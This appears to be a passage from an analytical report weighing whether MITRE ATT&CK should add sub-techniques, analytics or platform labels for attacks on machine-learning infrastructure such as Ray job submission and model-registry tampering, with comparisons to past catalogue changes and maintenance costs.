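Someone has to write each new catalogue entry and check it at every release. When an entry changes, security teams also have to fix the rules and reports that refer to it. An entry for job submission is worth this effort only if its content would stay accurate for years and the same detail couldn't be kept somewhere easier to maintain.

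### MITRE's criteria for a new entry

When someone proposes a new behaviour, MITRE can create a technique, create a sub-technique or widen an existing entry to include it. According to Strom and colleagues, the choice depends on whether attackers carry out the behaviour in much the same way as an existing technique, whether it needs different detection or mitigations, and whether defenders would think of it as separate. If there is no real difference on these points, the behaviour belongs in an existing entry.

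MITRE also looks for evidence that attackers use the behaviour. Strom and colleagues recognise four kinds:

- Reported: public sources describe real use.
- Reported, non-public: private sources describe real use, and the technique itself is publicly known.
- Underreported: attackers probably use it, but reports are missing or too sensitive to share.
- Unreported: researchers have published the method, but nobody knows of an attack.

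MITRE uses its discretion for the last two, so a lack of public cases makes an entry harder to justify but doesn't rule it out. In its current FAQ, MITRE still names public threat intelligence and incident reports as its main source.

The three machine-learning behaviours do differently on these criteria:

| Behaviour | Evidence of use | Different detection? | Different controls? | Likely result |
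|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job submission | Two public campaigns | Yes, the scheduler's job record | Yes, a login for whoever submits jobs | New sub-technique |
| Artifact tampering | Real cases of code hidden in model files; mainly research on companies' own registries | Yes, file hashes and training records | Partly, a signature check at loading | Widen existing entries for now |
| Checkpoint access | A few intrusions that reached models | Mostly no | No | More detail in an existing entry |

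Job submission has the best case for a finer entry, because T1190 omits both the log that shows it and the login it needs. But it closely resembles the misuse of Software Deployment Tools (T1072), which is a reason to make it a sub-technique of T1072 rather than a separate technique.

For artifact tampering, MITRE could widen Implant Internal Image (T1525) to cover any stored file that runs code when a system deploys it, and mention model weights under Stored Data Manipulation. It could wait to add a separate entry until there is a documented intrusion into a company's registry. Widening T1525 would still create work for users, who would have to check what they had mapped to the old definition, because a change of scope is a major revision under MITRE's rules.

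Checkpoint access doesn't qualify as a separate technique, mainly because it isn't distinct enough. Intruders have reached private models, but defenders use much the same storage logs and permissions to protect them as they do for any other valuable file. MITRE kept SQL injection within T1190 (Exploit Public-Facing Application) for a similar reason.

### What happened when ATT&CK added or split categories

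In October 2019, MITRE added or updated 36 techniques for attacks on cloud services. Public incident reports were scarce, but MITRE went ahead because of "overwhelming demand". Outside contributors supplied almost all the ideas for techniques. Most of the people it consulted saw the cloud as an extension of a company's network, so MITRE put the techniques in the existing catalogue instead of building a new one.

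That reasoning suits a Ray cluster, which is also part of a company's network. The demand is less clear, since the companies in MITRE's Secure AI project concentrated on language models and agents.

MITRE named several of the new cloud platforms after products, such as Azure AD (Microsoft's login service) and Office 365. Five years later, in version 16, MITRE replaced these two and Google Workspace with Identity Provider and Office Suite. Microsoft had renamed Azure AD the year before. A platform called "Ray" or "MLflow" could go out of date in the same way, whereas "job scheduler" and "model registry" should outlast both products.

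Microsoft published a matrix of attacks on Kubernetes in 2020, and ATT&CK added containers as a platform a year later. Microsoft's matrix could name particular tools, such as Kubeflow, while ATT&CK named its sub-technique, Container Orchestration Job, after the function and gave Kubernetes as an example. ATT&CK has kept adding detail on such infrastructure. ThaiCERT's *MITRE Releases ATT&CK Framework Version 18 with Enhanced Threat Detection* (2025) lists Kubernetes, cloud databases and software build and release pipelines among the subjects of new techniques. A specialised catalogue can therefore come first, and the general one can later adopt the entries that prove durable.

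Broad categories can change too. In April 2026, MITRE split the Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth, for attackers who hide, and Defense Impairment, for attackers who break security tools. According to D3 Security's *MITRE ATT&CK v19 Drops April 28* (2026), most technique IDs stayed the same and only the tactic above them changed. D3 sells software that automates such updates, but it expects well-organised teams to adapt within one short work cycle.

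The exception was Impair Defenses (T1562). MITRE merged it and two of its sub-techniques into a new technique, Disable or Modify Tools (T1685), and reissued the other sub-techniques under new IDs. If the retailer had a rule labelled T1562.001 that detected an intruder switching off a security tool, the rule would still work, but its label would no longer be valid.

According to Elastic's *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19*, Elastic updates the labels on its prebuilt rules automatically, but customers have to change their custom rules by hand. For each rule still under Defense Evasion, someone has to decide whether the attacker is hiding or breaking something.

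MITRE reused Defense Evasion's old ID, TA0005, for Stealth, and each Elastic alert keeps the label it had when it was created. If the retailer searches a year of alerts for TA0005, the results will mix alerts labeled Defense Evasion with alerts labeled Stealth.

In the same release, MITRE also revoked nine techniques in ATT&CK's catalogue for industrial systems and reissued them as sub-techniques. For example, Default Credentials became a sub-technique of Insecure Credentials. If job submission is likely to end up under a broader technique, starting it there would take less work than publishing it separately and moving it later.

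Product detail can go out of date quickly. A catalogue entry describing Ray's default for token authentication would have needed three revisions in about a year, while one with the instruction "require a login for job submission" would have needed none.

### How quickly the catalogues grow

MITRE publishes separate counts of techniques and sub-techniques for business networks:

| | October 2024 (v16) | October 2025 (v18) | April 2026 (v19) | October 2026 (v20) |
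|---|---|---|---|---|
| Techniques | 203 | 216 | 222 | 227 |
| Sub-techniques | 453 | 475 | 475 | 479 |
| Detection strategies | – | 691 | 697 | 703 |
| Analytics | – | 1,739 | 1,758 | 1,770 |

MITRE added a net five techniques and four sub-techniques between versions 19 and 20, and a net 50 entries over the two years from version 16. Three entries for machine-learning workflows would therefore be a modest addition. They would need seven or eight analytics at the current average of about 2.5 per detection strategy.

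Entry counts understate the work of maintaining ATT&CK, because much of the effort goes into revising entries, which doesn't change the totals. Versions 18 and 19 both had 475 sub-techniques, even though MITRE retired or reissued every sub-technique of T1562 in between.

MITRE also depends on outside contributors, crediting about 60 in version 19 but only 12 in version 20. If an entry needs someone with a working knowledge of Ray's logs, finding a volunteer could take a long time.

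ATLAS is much smaller than ATT&CK and changes faster. MITRE counted 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques in the September 2025 release, which added 15 of those 112 entries, or 13%. The net growth in version 20 of ATT&CK was 1.3% of its entries. ATLAS's growth since September 2025 is harder to measure because the July 2026 data file includes no totals and the Secure AI project's figure combines new entries with revised ones.

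In the September 2025 release, MITRE also renamed LLM Plugin Compromise to AI Agent Tool Invocation, apparently because "plugin" was no longer the usual word for software that a language model can call.

The cost rises much faster if entries name products as well as operations. Suppose a catalogue has one entry for every combination of the two, with 2.5 analytics each, and someone checks every entry at both of the year's releases:

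| Design | Entries | Analytics | Checks per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 operations | 3 | about 8 | 6 |
| 8 products × 3 operations | 24 | 60 | 48 |
| 6 operations | 6 | 15 | 12 |
| 20 products × 6 operations | 120 | 300 | 240 |

These are upper limits, because not every product performs every operation. MLflow's registry, for instance, doesn't schedule training jobs across a cluster. Still, eight products and three operations would require almost half as many entries as ATT&CK gained in two years. Each new product would add three more entries, whereas a catalogue organised by operation would need only a new log source.

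### ATT&CK Sync and the cost to users

Companies use ATT&CK IDs in detection rules, incident reports and lists of controls. Bergeron and Robbins (2025), in *Get in Sync with ATT&CK and CTID*, explain that the IDs usually refer to the ATT&CK version that was current when someone added them. MITRE publishes new versions twice a year, so the IDs gradually go out of date. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense therefore built ATT&CK Sync, which gives users a detailed list of the differences between the old and new versions they select.

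The Center has also built this comparison into its Mappings Editor, a tool for linking controls to techniques. The editor flags each link whose technique has changed and shows differences in the ID, name, description or mitigations. A person still has to decide whether the link is correct.

Even the Center's own work can fall behind. Its mapping of the Cloud Controls Matrix predates version 18. If MITRE added a job-submission entry, an auditor using that mapping wouldn't see it until someone updated the mapping.

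ATT&CK Sync makes changes easier to find, which weakens the argument that any new entry would be too disruptive. It helps less when one technique is split into two, because it can show that the old ID is gone but can't show whether the retailer's rule detects an attacker who is hiding or one who is disabling a tool.

### Do people agree on finer labels?

A finer catalogue is useful for comparing incidents only if analysts apply its labels consistently. *Your ATs to Ts* (2025), which links ATT&CK techniques to tasks for securing the software supply chain, treats mapping between frameworks as subjective. Virkud and colleagues found little agreement between vendors even on broad labels. Their results don't cover sub-techniques, so they can't show whether agreement falls further as labels become narrower.

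Finer entries probably reduce agreement between analysts, because each analyst has one more decision to make. As an invented example, suppose two analysts choose the same technique for 80% of incidents and, when they do, choose the same sub-technique 85% of the time. They would agree on the full label in 0.80 × 0.85 = 68% of cases. But a well-written sub-technique might make the choice of technique easier, since an analyst who sees an entry called "job submission" may no longer hesitate between T1190 and T1072.

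ATT&CK's hierarchy limits the effect of disagreements between analysts. Strom and colleagues advise using the parent technique if a report isn't specific enough to support a sub-technique. In the example, the analysts' labels would still match for 80% of incidents if a researcher compared only the parent techniques. Separate techniques would have no shared parent to compare, which is another reason to make job submission a sub-technique.

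Automatic labeling software has the same difficulty if the incident report omits the distinguishing detail. MITRE's campaign page for ShadowRay doesn't mention the Jobs API, so neither a person nor a program could reliably choose a job-submission label from that page alone.

### Five places to keep the detail

MITRE or someone else could record the details of these attacks in five places:

| Place | Who maintains it | Do old mappings survive? | Detection logic? | Controls? |
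|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure examples | MITRE, from published reports | Yes | No | No |
| Analytics under existing techniques | MITRE and contributors | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sub-techniques | MITRE and contributors | Yes, at the level of the parent | Yes | Yes |
| A new platform label | MITRE | Yes, until MITRE renames the label | Only if someone writes analytics for it | No |
| A separate catalogue | A vendor, a community or another MITRE team | Yes, if it keeps ATT&CK's IDs | Possibly | Possibly |

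Keeping the detail in procedure examples takes the least work. MITRE treats a new example as a minor revision, so nobody has to remap anything. It could add a sentence about the Jobs API to the ShadowRay page in the next release. Readers would then know where to look, but they would still have to write their own detection rules.

Analytics can hold more detail but take a little more work. MITRE could add an analytic based on scheduler records to the detection strategy for T1072 and list Ray's job log as one of the analytic's log sources. If Ray changed its log format, MITRE would need to revise only that log source entry.

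MITRE recently added detail to its coverage of industrial systems, mostly through analytics. Between versions 19 and 20, the number of analytics for these systems rose from 96 to 302, while the number of techniques and sub-techniques rose only from 97 to 104. MITRE says the detection strategies for these systems now take account of the platform and the kind of equipment involved. It could do the same for job schedulers and model registries without adding any techniques.

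This would be enough for checkpoint access, where the existing controls fit. It would leave a gap for job submission, because ATT&CK attaches mitigations to techniques and sub-techniques, not to analytics. A defender would get a rule for spotting the job but might not learn that the cluster should require a login.

Of the four options within ATT&CK, only sub-techniques provide both detection and controls, so they are the best place for job submission. Existing rules that cite T1072 would stay valid, and their owners could move them to the narrower label when convenient. Under Strom and colleagues' rules, mitigations also pass up from a sub-technique to its parent, so a login requirement written for job submission would appear under T1072 too.

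T1072 is an imperfect parent, however, because an analyst who thinks of ShadowRay mainly as an exposed server might look under T1190 and miss the new entry. MITRE could reduce this risk by linking to the new entry from T1190's description.

**A platform label**, such as "compute cluster", would let a defender filter the catalogue for entries that apply to training systems. ATT&CK already organises analytics by platform, so the label would give contributors an obvious place to put scheduler-based logic. But someone would have to decide whether it applied to each of ATT&CK's 706 techniques and sub-techniques. At ten minutes per entry, that would take almost 118 hours, not including time to write analytics. That's a lot of work for three behaviours, although it might be reasonable if ATT&CK later covers many more attacks on these systems.

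**A separate catalogue** can include product detail that MITRE would avoid. Amazon's catalogue of attacks on its cloud, for example, has its own entry for T1190. The entry adds Amazon Web Services as a platform but keeps the ATT&CK ID, so a rule mapped to T1190 fits both catalogues. It recommends monitoring network flow logs and Amazon's load balancer logs, which is more practical for an Amazon customer than general advice about web traffic.

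The entry also shows how such a copy can go out of date. Amazon last modified it in June 2025. It reproduces MITRE's older definition and presents its detection advice under data sources, which MITRE deprecated four months later. It appears to list no mitigations, and the flow logs it recommends would not reveal the theft of credentials through MLflow's webhooks.

Software makers could keep similar catalogues for their own products, since they are the first to know when a log field or default setting changes. However, they may not want to describe their product's design as a route for attackers. Anyscale spent years disputing that Ray's open Jobs API was a vulnerability, so an Anyscale catalogue might have left out the most important entry.

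Strom and colleagues suggest a separate model when little evidence of real attacks exists, or when the attacks don't involve computer networks. Neither condition applies to hostile Ray jobs. The first applies better to changed model weights, which ATLAS already covers. ATLAS could also hold an entry for job submission, and MITRE could add it sooner there than in ATT&CK because ATLAS has monthly releases. But ATLAS has no detection field, so the entry would depend on ATT&CK for the analytic, and the links between the two catalogues also need upkeep. For example, in the July 2026 data file, MITRE still links ATLAS's Defense Evasion tactic to TA0005, which has been the ID for Stealth in ATT&CK since April.
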